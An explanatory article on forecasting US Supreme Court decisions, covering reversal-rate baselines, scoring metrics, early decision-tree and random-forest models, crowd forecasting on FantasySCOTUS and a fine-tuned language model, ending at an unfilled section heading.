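# Predicting court rulings by machine and by crowd, and what it shows about modeling institutions that judge

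## What is being predicted when a court ruling is forecast, and what must a forecast beat?

Court forecasting is the practice of predicting how a court will decide a pending case. Lawyers have always done it informally for their clients, and in 1897 Oliver Wendell Holmes, who later sat on the US Supreme Court, defined law itself as prophecies of what courts will do. For over twenty years researchers have also made systematic forecasts, first with statistical models, then by pooling many people's predictions, and since 2023 with language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text that can read the documents in a case and answer questions about them. Most of this work concerns the Supreme Court. Its nine justices normally decide every argued case together, and each justice's vote is usually public, so forecasters have an unusually clear record to learn from.

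### How a case gets to a ruling

The Supreme Court almost always reviews a decision that another court has made, usually a federal court of appeals (a "circuit") or the highest court of a state. The losing side, called the petitioner, asks for a writ of certiorari, an order that brings the case up for review. The justices are generally free to refuse, and they nearly always do. The Court receives more than 7,000 requests a year, according to the U.S. Courts guide *Supreme Court Procedures*. Four of the nine justices must vote to take a case.

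Once the U.S. Supreme Court takes a case, both sides file written briefs, and outside groups may file their own with the Court's permission. The lawyers then argue the case, typically for thirty minutes a side, and spend most of that time answering the justices' questions. Arguments run from October through April. Within days of an argument, the justices meet alone, without even their clerks. They state their views and then vote, each time starting with the Chief Justice and continuing by seniority. A justice from the majority then drafts the opinion. Rarely, a justice switches sides after reading the drafts, and a draft dissent becomes the ruling. The public sees the result only when the Court releases the opinion, usually by the end of June or early July, so forecasters score their predictions against the published votes, not the private ones. If a justice sits out and the rest tie, the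 lower court's decision stands.

The Court names each term for the year in which it opens, so October Term 2024 (OT2024) ran from October 2024 to mid-2025. Recent terms have produced roughly 55 to 60 argued decisions. Supreme Court Report's *October Term 2025* counts 57 for OT2025, of which 23 were unanimous, 16 split 6–3 and seven split 5–4. Ballotpedia's *Robe & Gavel* (2026) counts 68 rulings for the same term. Vladeck (2026), in *Closing the Book on OT2025*, complains that almost nobody, the Court included, keeps accurate statistics from term to term. He also counts 133 rulings by the full Court that term on emergency applications, which ask for quick relief outside the normal schedule. Forecasts of argued cases exclude these emergency rulings.

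### What a forecast covers

Most models predict whether the Court will affirm (uphold) or reverse (overturn) the lower court's judgment. They give each case a single label, even though the justices can affirm one part of a judgment and reverse another. Many also predict each justice's vote, and adding up the votes gives a margin.

Even recording the vote margin takes some judgment. In *Glossip v. Oklahoma*, an OT2024 case about false testimony at a murder trial, only eight justices took part, and Justice Barrett joined part of the majority opinion and part of the dissent. *Final Stat Pack for the 2024-25 term* (Truscott and Feldman, 2025) lists the vote as 5–3, but counting Barrett with the majority would make it 6–2.

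The bigger loss is that "affirm" and "reverse" leave out the legal grounds of a ruling and how far it reaches. In *NRC v. Texas*, also from OT2024, an appeals court had thrown out a Nuclear Regulatory Commission action in a dispute over nuclear waste storage. The Supreme Court reversed because the challenger had no right to take the matter to court under the relevant statute. A forecaster who predicted "reverse" would have received full credit, but could well have expected a ruling on whether the agency had acted lawfully, a question the majority never reached.

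*How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* (Feldman 2026) gives similar cases from the October 2025 term. Reporters who heard the argument in *Louisiana v. Callais*, about the Voting Rights Act, correctly predicted the direction of the ruling, but its scope was harder to foresee. In *Trump v. Barbara*, on birthright citizenship, observers correctly expected the administration to lose, but which justices would vote on each side was much less obvious. People who have to comply with a ruling need to know its grounds and scope at least as much as who won, so even an accurate affirm-or-reverse forecast gives them only part of what they need.

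### Why "reverse" is the forecast to beat

If all you know about a case is that the Supreme Court has agreed to hear it, reversal is the best guess. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz 2026) analysed 56 cases from October Term 2024, and the Court reversed in 41 of them. Predicting "reverse" every time, known as the always-reverse baseline, would therefore have scored 73%, so a model that scored 70% that term would have done worse than the baseline.

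The reversal rate is high because the Court chooses its cases, through certiorari. Justices who think a lower court got it right have little reason to use one of sixty or so places on the docket to say so, and mostly they let the decision stand by refusing the case. The cases they take therefore tend to be ones where at least some of them doubt the decision. Litigants have also settled many disputes long before this point. Feldman mentions a related theory, that justices have more to gain by overturning decisions than by upholding them. But the Court also takes cases to settle disagreements between circuits, and in those the decision under review may well be correct. The 73% reversal rate covers fewer than one in a hundred of the decisions that losing parties ask the justices to review, so it doesn't mean that lower courts get 73% of their cases wrong.

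The baseline of always predicting reversal changes from year to year. Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates* shows that the Court has reversed in 71% of its decisions since OT2007, with a low of about 63% in OT2011 and a high of about 82% in OT2021. A model with a steady 75% accuracy would have beaten that baseline by about twelve points in OT2011 and trailed it by about seven in OT2021. The baseline may be lower again in OT2025, since Overley (2026), in *After Tense Terms, Hints Of High Court Harmony With Circuits*, reported that the justices found fault with circuit rulings less often that term than in the terms before. The counting method matters less. For OT2024, Truscott and Feldman count 44 reversals in 59 decisions from the federal circuits, and Ballotpedia, which adds state courts, counts 47 in 63, both about 75%.

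The baseline is lower for individual votes because the dissenters in a 6–3 reversal voted to affirm. Of the 501 votes in Stiglitz's OT2024 data, 328 (65%) were to reverse.

### Eight votes right and the case wrong

The difference between predicting votes and predicting cases matters throughout the field. Vote-level accuracy is the share of individual justices' votes that a forecaster gets right, and case-level accuracy is the share of case outcomes. The two can differ widely for the same forecaster.

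Suppose the Court reverses a decision 5–4, and a forecaster predicts every vote correctly except that of one justice in the majority. The forecast is then 5–4 to affirm, so the forecaster is right about 89% of the votes but wrong about the outcome.

A forecast can also get the outcome right and most of the votes wrong. Suppose a forecaster expects justices A through E to reverse and F through I to affirm, but E through I reverse and A through D affirm. The forecaster correctly predicted a 5–4 reversal but got only E's vote right.

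No forecaster is that unlucky in practice, but smaller gaps between vote accuracy and case accuracy still change the rankings. On FantasySCOTUS, a website that combines many people's predictions, the crowd got about 80% of votes and 76% of cases right in OT2024. Stiglitz's model, a language model that he fine-tuned (trained further on examples of one task) to predict justices' votes, got 74% of votes and 82% of cases right. Case accuracy matters more to a litigant, who wants to know who wins, while a scholar who studies the justices will care more about votes.

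Models that give each justice a probability must also account for the fact that justices don't vote independently. Suppose each of the nine has a 60% chance of voting to reverse. If their votes were independent, the chance of five or more votes to reverse would be 73%. If all nine always voted together, it would be 60%. So identical vote forecasts can yield different case forecasts, depending on how strongly the modeler assumes the votes are correlated. Stiglitz estimates this correlation from earlier cases and then simulates every case 10,000 times.

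### Scoring a forecast

Accuracy, the simplest score, is the share of forecasts that turn out right. The rates that Stiglitz reports for his model in OT2024 work out to these counts:

| | Court affirmed | Court reversed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model forecast "affirm" | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Model forecast "reverse" | 8 | 39 | 47 |
| Total | 15 | 41 | 56 |

The model forecast 46 of the 56 cases correctly (7 affirmances and 39 reversals), an accuracy of 82%. Always forecasting a reversal gets 41 right. The five-case difference comes entirely from the nine cases in which the model forecast an affirmance, since the two forecasts were identical everywhere else. Seven of those nine forecasts were correct, and coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in eleven. This is decent evidence that the model picks up something real, but it is far from conclusive, and Stiglitz himself urges caution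 about so small a sample.

Precision is the share of forecasts of a given outcome that prove correct. For affirmances it is 7 / 9, or 78%. Recall is the share of cases with that outcome that were forecast correctly, here 7 / 15, or 47%. The model was usually right when it forecast an affirmance, but it missed more than half of the actual affirmances. Always-reverse has a recall of 100% for reversals and zero for affirmances, which accuracy alone does not show. For this reason researchers often report the F1 score, a kind of average (the harmonic mean) of precision and recall that is low if either one is low. For the model's affirmances it is 2 × 0.78 × 0.47 / (0.78 + 0.47), or 0.58.

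All of these scores treat a forecast as a yes or a no. But many forecasters give probabilities, and a 55% chance of reversal is a different claim from a 95% chance. Calibration measures how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of ten cases a 70% chance of reversal and the Court reverses in seven, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If the Court reverses in nine, the forecasts were 20 percentage points too low. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell one case from another, though. Someone who gave every case in OT2024 a 73% chance of reversal would have been almost perfectly calibrated.

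The Brier score also reflects how well a forecaster separates likely reversals from unlikely ones. A reversal counts as 1 and an affirmance as 0, and the score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if the Court reverses, and (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64, if it affirms. Two such forecasts, one followed by a reversal and the other by an affirmance, average 0.34.

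The lead of Stiglitz's model over a naive forecaster depends on which naive forecaster is chosen. The model scored 0.16 for OT2024. Stiglitz compares it with a forecaster certain of reversal in all 56 cases, who would have scored 0.27. A forecaster who gave every case a 71% chance of reversal, the long-run rate, would have scored 0.20, which removes much of the model's lead.

### Testing on later cases

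A model can fit old cases well and still be useless on new ones, because with enough adjustable parts it will pick up accidents of the old cases along with the real patterns. An out-of-sample test checks for this by using only cases decided after all the cases the model learned from. Stiglitz trained on OT2010 to OT2023 and tested on OT2024. A common alternative in machine learning is to set aside cases at random, but then the model trains on some OT2024 cases and is tested on others. Cases in one term share conditions such as the public mood and relations among the justices, and the model could learn about those conditions from later rulings, which no real forecaster could do.

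That is one form of leakage, the presence in a model's inputs of information that would not have existed before the decision. Leakage can be subtle. Unanimous decisions tend to come out sooner than divided ones, so the date of a decision is evidence about the votes. Someone forecasting in June can see that a case from October is still pending, but someone forecasting on the day of argument cannot know how long the justices will take. Stiglitz reran a 2017 model by Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman on OT2024, and it predicted 75% of cases correctly. When he removed the inputs that nobody could have had at the time of argument, it predicted 73% correctly. The difference was one case out of 56, but it was the model's entire lead over always-reverse. The problem is more awkward with language models, because their training text may include news reports of the ruling they are supposed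 to forecast.

Even a properly run out-of-sample test measures a model's accuracy only in the term tested. Justices retire, and technical areas of law turn partisan. Researchers call this drift, meaning change over time that makes past patterns a worse guide. A model that scores well in one term can therefore do worse in the next.

The earliest quantitative studies of the Court described votes the justices had already cast rather than forecasting new ones. In 1941 the political scientist C. Herman Pritchett noted that justices with identical facts and comparable legal training still came to different conclusions. He tabulated who had dissented with whom since 1939 and found two camps, which matched the justices' reputations as liberals or conservatives. Apart from two justices, nobody joined a dissent by a member of the other camp. Pritchett published a book on the subject, *The Roosevelt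 Court*, in 1948. By 1963 there had been two decades of such work, and another political scientist, S. Sidney Ulmer, used the computing methods of the day to find regularities in how justices voted across issues and types of party.

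## What did the first statistical models of the Supreme Court get right?

In the autumn of 2002, law professors Theodore Ruger and Pauline Kim and political science professors Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn went further than Pritchett and Ulmer by trying to forecast every argued case of a Supreme Court term before the Court decided it. For each case, they posted one forecast from a statistical model and others from legal specialists on a public website before oral argument. *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004) and the shorter *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004) report the results.

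### Six facts about each case

The model learned from 628 cases, all those that the same nine justices had decided together since Stephen Breyer joined the Court in 1994. Eight years without a new justice is unusual, and it gave the project a long record for every member of the Court. For each case the professors recorded six facts that anyone could look up before argument:

- the circuit the case came from (a state court case went under the federal circuit that covers the state)
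- the area of law
- the type of petitioner, such as an employer or the United States
- the type of respondent, the side that won in the lower court
- whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative
- whether the petitioner argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional

The labels "liberal" and "conservative" follow a coding scheme by the political scientist Harold Spaeth. For example, a ruling for a criminal defendant normally counts as liberal. None of the model's inputs describe the precedents, the wording of the statute or the quality of the arguments. Martin and colleagues chose the inputs because they were available and could plausibly matter, but had no theory of why they would.

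### Walking a case through a tree

The project used the 628 cases to build classification trees, also called decision trees. A classification tree is a series of questions about a case, where each answer leads either to another question or to a prediction. An algorithm chooses the questions by trying every way of dividing the past cases in two and keeping the one that best separates votes to affirm from votes to reverse. It then repeats this within each group.

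To choose each split in a tree, the algorithm needs a measure of how mixed a group of votes is. A common one is the Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of votes to reverse. It is 0 when all the votes go one way and 0.5 when they split evenly. Suppose a justice voted to reverse in 60 of 100 past cases, which gives an impurity of 0.48. Dividing the cases by the direction of the lower court's ruling might show that the justice voted to reverse 45 of 50 liberal rulings and 15 of 50 conservative ones. Those groups have impurities of 0.18 and 0.42, or 0.30 on average. If dividing by whether the petitioner is an employer lowers the average only to 0.47, the algorithm will start the tree with the direction of the ruling.

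The decision tree for Justice Sandra Day O'Connor started with whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative. If it was liberal, the tree predicted she would vote to reverse. If it was conservative and came from the Second, Third, D.C. or Federal Circuit, the tree predicted she would vote to affirm. For conservative rulings from other courts, the prediction depended on whether the United States was the respondent and then on the area of law.

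*Grutter v. Bollinger* was a challenge to the University of Michigan Law School's use of race in admissions. The Sixth Circuit had upheld the policy, and the project coded that decision as a liberal ruling in a civil rights case. The first question was therefore enough to forecast that O'Connor would vote to reverse. She instead voted to affirm and wrote the majority opinion.

On the same day, the Court decided *Gratz v. Bollinger*, about the same university's undergraduate admissions. The case had the same characteristics, so the tree gave the same forecast, and this time O'Connor did vote against the university. No tree grown on those six facts could have got both of her votes right, or both of Justice Breyer's, because cases with identical inputs must get identical forecasts. Breyer also sided with the law school and against the undergraduate program.

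### How eleven trees made one forecast

The full model had eleven trees. One forecast whether the Court would rule unanimously in the liberal direction, and another whether it would rule unanimously in the conservative direction. If exactly one of them forecast unanimity, the model used that forecast. Otherwise it used the other nine trees, one per justice, and the majority of their forecasts became the forecast for the case. All of the trees forecast votes as liberal or conservative. The project's website at Washington University explains how these convert to votes to affirm or reverse. For example, a liberal vote on a conservative lower-court ruling counts as a vote to reverse.

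Some justices' trees used another justice's predicted vote as an input. Justice David Souter's tree, which MIT OpenCourseWare uses as a teaching example, began with Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's predicted vote and agreed with it in every branch. Sherry (2004), in *What's Law Got to Do With It?*, traced these links through the whole model. She concluded that the forecasts for Ginsburg, Breyer and Souter depended heavily on O'Connor's, while those for Rehnquist, Kennedy and Thomas depended heavily on Scalia's. This makes sensible use of the fact that justices vote in groups, but one wrong forecast for O'Connor could make three others wrong.

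The human forecasters were 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers. Thirty-eight of the 83 had clerked for a Supreme Court justice, and five were current or former law school deans. The project tried to get three specialists in the subject of each case. They received the lower court's opinion and references to the briefs, and could consult anything else they liked except one another. Like the model, they had to predict before oral argument whether the Court and each justice would affirm or reverse.

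### The model beat the experts, but what about the baseline?

The model forecast 51 of 68 cases correctly, or 75%. The experts made 171 forecasts of the same cases and got 101 right, or 59%. On individual votes the two were about equally accurate, at 66.7% for the model and 67.9% for the experts. The project excluded eight of the 76 cases the Court heard that term: three dismissed without an opinion, two that ended in a tie and three that were too ambiguous to code.

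If the model and the experts had been equally good, a gap in case accuracy as large as 75% against 59% would occur about one time in forty. But that calculation treats the 171 expert forecasts as independent, and they weren't, since two or three experts usually forecast the same case and could all be misled by the same thing. Martin and colleagues also combined the experts' forecasts on each case by majority vote. This panel got 40 cases right and 21 wrong, which is 66%, and the other seven cases were ties between two experts. The model's lead over the panel is not statistically significant, however those seven cases are treated. So the model clearly did better than a typical single expert, and probably better than the panel.

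The model matched the experts on votes but beat them on cases because the experts' correct votes were less often the deciding ones. The experts did best on the justices at the two ideological ends, whose votes seldom decide a case, and worst on O'Connor. *Nine Justices, Ten Years* (Jackson and Vignarajah 2004), a statistical review of the 1994 to 2003 terms, found that she was in the majority in more than three-quarters of the 5–4 decisions, more often than any colleague. The model predicted her votes much better than the experts did, and it also did better on Kennedy and Rehnquist.

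The shorter article does not report how many cases a forecaster would have got right by always predicting reversal. By Jackson and Vignarajah's count, the Court reversed or vacated (set aside) the decision below in 66.7% of the certiorari cases it decided in OT2002. Joyner's blog post *9th Circuit* quotes another count of 59 out of 80 cases, or 74%. At those rates, always predicting reversal would have been right in about 45 to 50 of the project's 68 cases, since the project counted vacated and partly reversed decisions as reversals. The model was right in 51, a lead of one to six cases.

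The always-reverse baseline was also unusually easy to beat in OT2002. The Court affirmed in a third of its certiorari cases that term, the highest share in the ten terms that Jackson and Vignarajah cover. In the other nine terms, it reversed or vacated in 74% to 86% of them, and a model with a steady 75% accuracy would have trailed always-reverse in eight of those nine.

On either count, the experts did worse than a rule that always predicts reversal. Their forecasts differed from that rule only when they predicted that the Court would affirm, so they must have been wrong more often than right in those cases. They seem to have given too little weight to the fact that the Court had taken the case.

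Two details of the project's procedure weaken the result a little. A software bug garbled some of the forecasts that the professors first posted, and the 75% figure comes from the corrected set. The bug affected how the program read the trees and not the trees themselves, so fixing it wasn't the same as tuning the model after the fact, but the 75% doesn't describe the forecasts exactly as first posted. The inputs were also less objective than they look. Spaeth later recoded about 34 of the cases that the professors had coded themselves, and according to Sherry, he gave 16 of them a different code. One changed code can send a case down a different branch of a tree.

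### Which cases suited the model, and which the lawyers

The model's accuracy relative to the experts varied widely with the subject of the case. *Forecasting the Decisions of the US Supreme Court* (Vaughan Williams, 2015) reports that in cases about economic activity, the model predicted 87.5% of outcomes correctly and the experts 51.3%. The model also led by about 20 points in civil rights and criminal procedure. The experts led by 73.7% to 50% in cases about judicial power, which are mostly decided on narrow procedural questions.

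Sherry's breakdown by justice shows how wide the gaps could be. These are the percentages of votes forecast correctly for three of the justices:

| Justice | Economic activity: model | Economic activity: experts | Judicial power: model | Judicial power: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalia | 75.0 | 48.7 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| O'Connor | 86.7 | 55.6 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| Ginsburg | 62.5 | 59.0 | 12.5 | 94.7 |

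The model correctly predicted one of Ginsburg's eight votes in the judicial power cases (12.5%), while coin tosses would get four right on average.

In one of those cases, *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete*, a worker had sued in state court under a federal statute, and the question was whether the statute's wording stopped the employer from moving the case to federal court. All three experts correctly forecast a unanimous affirmance, while the model forecast a 5–4 reversal. The answer depended on how to read a phrase in the statute, which the lawyers could consider but the model's six inputs did not cover.

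The experts' knowledge could also mislead them. In *Eldred v. Ashcroft*, three experts forecast that the Court would strike down a law extending the term of copyrights. The model correctly forecast that the Court would uphold it, which it did 7–2. Sherry suspects wishful thinking, because specialists in copyright thought the law deeply flawed and may have assumed that the justices would agree. She was on the panel herself and admits that she was wrong about the outcome of all three cases she forecast, all of which the model got right.

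But these comparisons rest on only 16 cases about economic activity and eight about judicial power. Sherry argues that four of the 16 belong under federalism or judicial power, and moving them would change the scores. The general pattern, that the experts did relatively well on technical questions, is more reliable than any particular percentage.

Practising attorneys did far better than academics, with 92% of their forecasts correct against 53%, according to Vaughan Williams. For those rates to fit the overall total, the attorneys must have made about 25 of the 171 forecasts and got about 23 right. A forecaster who is right 70% of the time would do that well only about once in a hundred tries, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the result. But the attorneys forecast different cases from the academics, possibly easier ones. Having clerked at the Court made little difference. Former clerks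 were right 61% of the time, and those who had clerked for a sitting justice were right 54% of the time.

### From one tree to a forest

Sherry also noticed an odd rule in Scalia's tree. It predicted that he would affirm certain liberal rulings from the First, Third, Sixth, Seventh, Eighth or D.C. Circuit, and reverse those from anywhere else. She could find nothing these circuits had in common, and suspected coincidence.

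She may well have been right. There are 4,095 ways to divide thirteen circuits into two groups, and an algorithm that picks the best one for a few hundred votes will often find one that fits by accident. Single trees are prone to this problem, called overfitting, and a small change in the training cases can produce a quite different tree. *Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2014) made overfitting its main technical criticism of the 2002 model.

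A random forest reduces the problem by growing many decision trees and combining their forecasts. Each tree trains on a random sample of past votes, in which some votes appear more than once and others not at all. At each split, the algorithm can choose from only a few randomly selected inputs. An accidental pattern in the circuits will then tend to appear in only some of the trees and be outvoted by the rest, while a real pattern will appear in most of them.

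The randomness is meant to make the trees err in different ways. If each tree's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two trees have correlation ρ, the average of n trees has error variance ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n. Adding trees shrinks only the second term, so the randomness helps by making the trees less alike, which lowers ρ and shrinks the first term.

The 2014 model used a close relative of the random forest and more than ninety inputs. It correctly forecast 69.7% of 7,700 cases from 1953 to 2013, and 70.9% of the justices' votes. The Court reversed in 65.9% of those cases, so the model did just under four percentage points better than always guessing reversal. All of that lead came from the 1,242 cases in which it forecast an affirmance. It was right in 62% of them, but it missed seven out of ten actual affirmances.

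### Two centuries of forecasts

Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, extended the method back to 1816, covering about 28,000 cases and 240,000 votes. They simulated forecasting each term in order, using a random forest trained only on earlier terms. After each term they added five trees to the forest, and when a justice joined or left they grew a new one.

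A decision tree built to predict O'Connor's votes was useless once she retired. Katz and colleagues avoided this problem by using one random forest for all the justices and describing each justice partly by their record: how often they voted to reverse, how often they dissented, and how far their usual ideological direction was from that of the ruling under review.

The model got 70.2% of cases and 71.9% of votes right. The baseline, which forecast whichever outcome was most common over the previous ten terms, got 67.5% of cases and 66.2% of votes right. Always forecasting a reversal would be a poor baseline for two centuries of rulings, because the Court reversed in only about 40% of the cases in the data, and reversal became the usual outcome only in recent decades. Forecasting whichever outcome has been most common since the beginning wouldn't work either, because that rule would still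 forecast affirmances today.

The model therefore led by 2.7 points on cases and 5.7 on votes. Katz and colleagues had also helped the baseline by using hindsight to pick a length, ten terms, that was nearly the best for it. A lead of 2.7 points over 28,000 cases is about 750 cases, far too many to explain by luck.

The lead was uneven, however:

| Period | Model against the ten-term window |
|---|---|
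| First decades after 1816 | Struggled to beat it |
| After the Civil War, especially from 1888 | Consistently ahead |
| The century to 2015 as a whole | Ahead by nearly 5 points |
| Roberts Court, from 2005 | Lead dipped, also against always-reverse |

Katz and colleagues attribute the slow start partly to a shortage of training data and partly to the Court's less stable habits at the time. They could not say whether the dip after 2005 was a lasting change. The last row matters more than the other three for forecasting today's Court.

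### Both methods on OT2024

Stiglitz later reran the 2002 and 2017 methods on cases from October Term 2024. Clarence Thomas was the only justice from the 2002 model still on the Court, so Stiglitz had to build new decision trees with the 2002 method. That method got about 72% of cases right. The 2017 method got 75%, or 73% without the inputs that depend on when the Court ruled. Predicting a reversal in every case got 73%.

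Stiglitz points out that the older models scored about the same in OT2024 as when they were first published. However, the baseline had risen, from a 66% reversal rate between 1953 and 2013 to 73% in OT2024. A model that forecasts "reverse" most of the time will score higher when the Court reverses more, even if it is no better at telling cases apart.

One term of 56 cases is too small a sample to show that the models have lost their edge. A model with exactly the 2014 record would forecast an affirmance in about one case in six and be right in 62% of those. In a 56-case term, it would make about nine such forecasts and more often than not finish ahead of always-reverse, but by chance alone it would finish behind in nearly one term in four. The OT2024 result means more because it agrees with the dip that Katz and colleagues had already found after 2005. A later model that added information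 from oral argument predicted 74% of cases correctly, though in a test that mixed cases from the same terms.

Katz and colleagues argue that a model can fairly use the number of days between argument and decision, because a forecaster can start the count at zero on the day of argument and update the forecast every day until the Court rules. That is true, but the published accuracy is then the accuracy of the last forecast, made on the day of the ruling. A litigant deciding whether to settle just after argument would have to rely on a much earlier forecast.

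The Court's behavior can drift when justices are replaced, but also when its membership stays the same. The same nine justices reversed or vacated in 67% of cases in OT2002 and 86% the next term. The predictive value of an input, such as the circuit a case came from, can change just as quickly. Sherry notes that the Court reversed 64% of the cases it took from the Fourth Circuit in OT2001 and all of them in OT2002. Individual justices can change too. Jackson and Vignarajah found that O'Connor's rates of agreement with the Court's liberal and conservative wings grew closer together over eight terms, until OT2003 broke the trend.

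This makes it hard to decide how much past data to use. The ten-term window's success suggests that older patterns of reversal predict current rulings poorly. Stiglitz trained his own model only on cases since 2010 because he feared that older ones would dilute the relevant information, which left him about a thousand decisions. Katz and colleagues had 28,000, but most came from periods when the Court affirmed more often than it reversed.

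## When does a crowd of people predict better than a model?

A statistical model needs many past votes to learn how the justices behave, and its predictions can't reflect a change in the Court until the change appears in new votes. People who follow the Court may notice sooner, from a speech, a separate opinion or a question at oral argument. But one person's forecasts are unreliable, as the 2002 experts showed. Crowd forecasting is meant to fix this by combining many people's forecasts of the same case.

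Most of the evidence on crowds comes from FantasySCOTUS, a free game that works like a fantasy sports league and is open to anyone. Law professor Josh Blackman launched it in 2009, before he worked on the 2014 and 2017 models. By FantasySCOTUS's own count, more than 25,000 people took part in its first five seasons, including lawyers, academics, law students and members of the public. According to WisBlawg's *Supreme Court Fantasy League* (2009), players at the launch had to forecast whether the Court would affirm or reverse, how the vote would split and which justices would be in the majority. Players now forecast each justice's vote and earn ten points for each correct one. The rules let them enter or change a forecast until the Court releases its decision.

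About 5,000 members made 11,000 forecasts in the first season, OT2009. Blackman (2011) reported in *My New Article* that the players he and his co-authors classed as experts predicted 64.7% of cases correctly. The 2002 experts got 59% right, but the difference was not statistically significant. The three highest scorers averaged 75.7%, slightly above the 2002 model's 75%. But Blackman could identify those three only after the season, and the best three of several thousand players will have high scores even if their success was largely luck.

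### How errors cancel, and which ones don't

Suppose three people each forecast 70% of cases correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. All three are right in 34.3% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and exactly two are right in another 44.1% (3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3). A majority vote is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With nine such people, the majority is right 90% of the time.

Now suppose that in one case out of five, something misleads everybody, such as a justice who asks hostile questions of the side he will later vote for. In the other cases, each person is right 87.5% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Each person's overall accuracy is still 70%, but a majority vote of three people is right only 76.6% of the time, and a majority vote of nine just under 80%. Even a crowd of a million would be right only 80% of the time, because extra people can't help with the cases that everyone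 gets wrong. The same limit applies to adding trees to a random forest.

Combining forecasts can even reduce accuracy. If three people are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35% of the time. The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result in 1785 that a majority vote magnifies its members' tendency to be right or wrong.

### 277,201 ways to form a crowd

In *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions*, Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017) used the league's records to find out which kinds of crowd forecast best. Their data covered 425 cases from OT2011 to OT2016, in which 7,284 players made 636,859 forecasts of individual votes. The average player took part in 1.09 terms, and only six people played in all six terms.

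To get one forecast out of these records, somebody has to decide whose forecasts count and by how much. Katz and colleagues varied four things:

- **Experience:** the rule can ignore players who have forecast fewer than a set number of cases, from 1 to 99.
- **Past record:** it can ignore players whose accuracy falls below 62% or 70%, or whose record could easily be luck.
- **Size:** it can keep only the top few players, from 1 to 99 of them, ranked by accuracy or by experience.
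- **Weighting:** it can count the remaining players equally, or give more weight to the higher-ranked ones.

One of the weighting schemes gives the player at rank r a weight of e^(−αr), where a larger α favors the leaders more. With three players and an α of 1, the first, second and third get 67%, 24% and 9% of the total weight, so the leader outvotes the other two combined. If α is 0.1, they get 37%, 33% and 30%, and the other two together can outvote the leader.

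Combining these choices gave 277,201 rules. Each rule predicted every vote in every case, using only records from cases the Court had already decided.

| Rule | Cases correct | Votes correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always reverse | 64.6% | 61.5% |
| Majority of all players | 66.4% | 65.5% |
| Player with the best record | 65.7% | 63.8% |
| Player with the best record, at least five cases | 72.8% | 72.2% |
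| Average of all 277,201 rules | about 74% | about 73.5% |
| Most accurate rule | 80.8% | 77.1% |

The majority vote of all players beat always predicting a reversal by only 1.8 percentage points, or about eight cases in six terms. The accuracy and F1 scores that Katz and colleagues report imply that this majority forecast an affirmance in about 55% of cases, while the Court affirmed in only about 35%. The typical player seems to have underestimated the chance of a reversal, as the 2002 experts did. A larger crowd couldn't cancel this error because so many players shared it.

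Following the player with the best record did no better. Without a minimum number of cases, a player could lead after a single correct forecast. Requiring five cases raised the accuracy of this method by seven points. But a player who tosses a coin for five cases has a one in 32 chance of getting them all right, so in a league of a thousand players, a perfect short record is often luck. Combining the forecasts of several good players raised accuracy further.

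The most accurate rule used only the 22 most accurate players among those who had forecast at least five cases, and weighted the top player about eight times as heavily as the 22nd. By the same calculation as before, it predicted affirmances about as often as the Court affirmed.

The 80.8% often quoted as the accuracy of crowds is the score of the best rule, chosen after the results were known. Although every forecast was out of sample, Katz and colleagues found the rule by scoring all 277,201 candidates on the same 425 cases, which nobody could have done in 2011. With 425 cases, luck alone typically moves a rule's score by about two points, so the top scorer among many good rules has usually had some luck. They call 80.8% a ceiling themselves. The average of about 74% is a better guide to what a forecaster could have expected when choosing a rule in advance.

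Even so, an average lead of 9.5 points is about 40 cases, and it hardly depended on the choice of rule. Only eight of the 277,201 rules failed to beat always guessing "reverse" at predicting case outcomes, and all eight took a simple majority of two players, which often ended in a tie. Requiring about ten players with ten cases each was enough to get close to the best results.

The league shrank from 1,951 active players in OT2013 to 621 in OT2016. In *Justice Alito*, an April 2026 post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Blackman wrote that interest had faded, partly because new members had made the Court more predictable, and that he now kept the league going mostly as a novelty. But a dedicated group still plays, and if ten or twenty experienced players are enough to predict well, losing casual ones may not matter much.

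### Good at votes, less impressive on cases

The FantasySCOTUS league's crowd predicted 81% of cases correctly in OT2021 and 75% in OT2022 (*Congratulations to Brady Kelly, the Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS OT 2022*, The Volokh Conspiracy). It predicted 83% correctly in OT2023 and 76% in OT2024 (Blackman, *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025).

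These scores are less impressive when compared with a baseline of always predicting reversal. In OT2021 the Court reversed in about 82% of its decisions by Ballotpedia's count, so the crowd did no better than the baseline. In OT2024 the crowd got 42 of 55 cases right, and the baseline would have got about 40. Stiglitz's language model got 46 of 56.

In OT2024 the crowd predicted 81% of votes correctly, compared with 65% for always-reverse, 68% for each of the two older statistical methods and 74% for Stiglitz's model. A 16-point lead over always-reverse on votes can produce a lead of only two cases because many of the extra votes are dissents. Someone who correctly names the three dissenters in a 6–3 reversal gets three more votes right than always-reverse does, but no more cases.

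So a crowd clearly predicts each justice's vote better than a model does. The evidence that it also predicts the winner better is weak for recent terms and stronger for the six terms in the 2017 study.

The 2002 experts are a poor benchmark for the crowd because they predicted individually and before oral argument. The gap between the crowd's 76% accuracy and the experts' 59% therefore combines the effects of better information, a larger group and a higher reversal rate, and doesn't show that fantasy-league players understand the Court better than law professors do.

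### What the players can see

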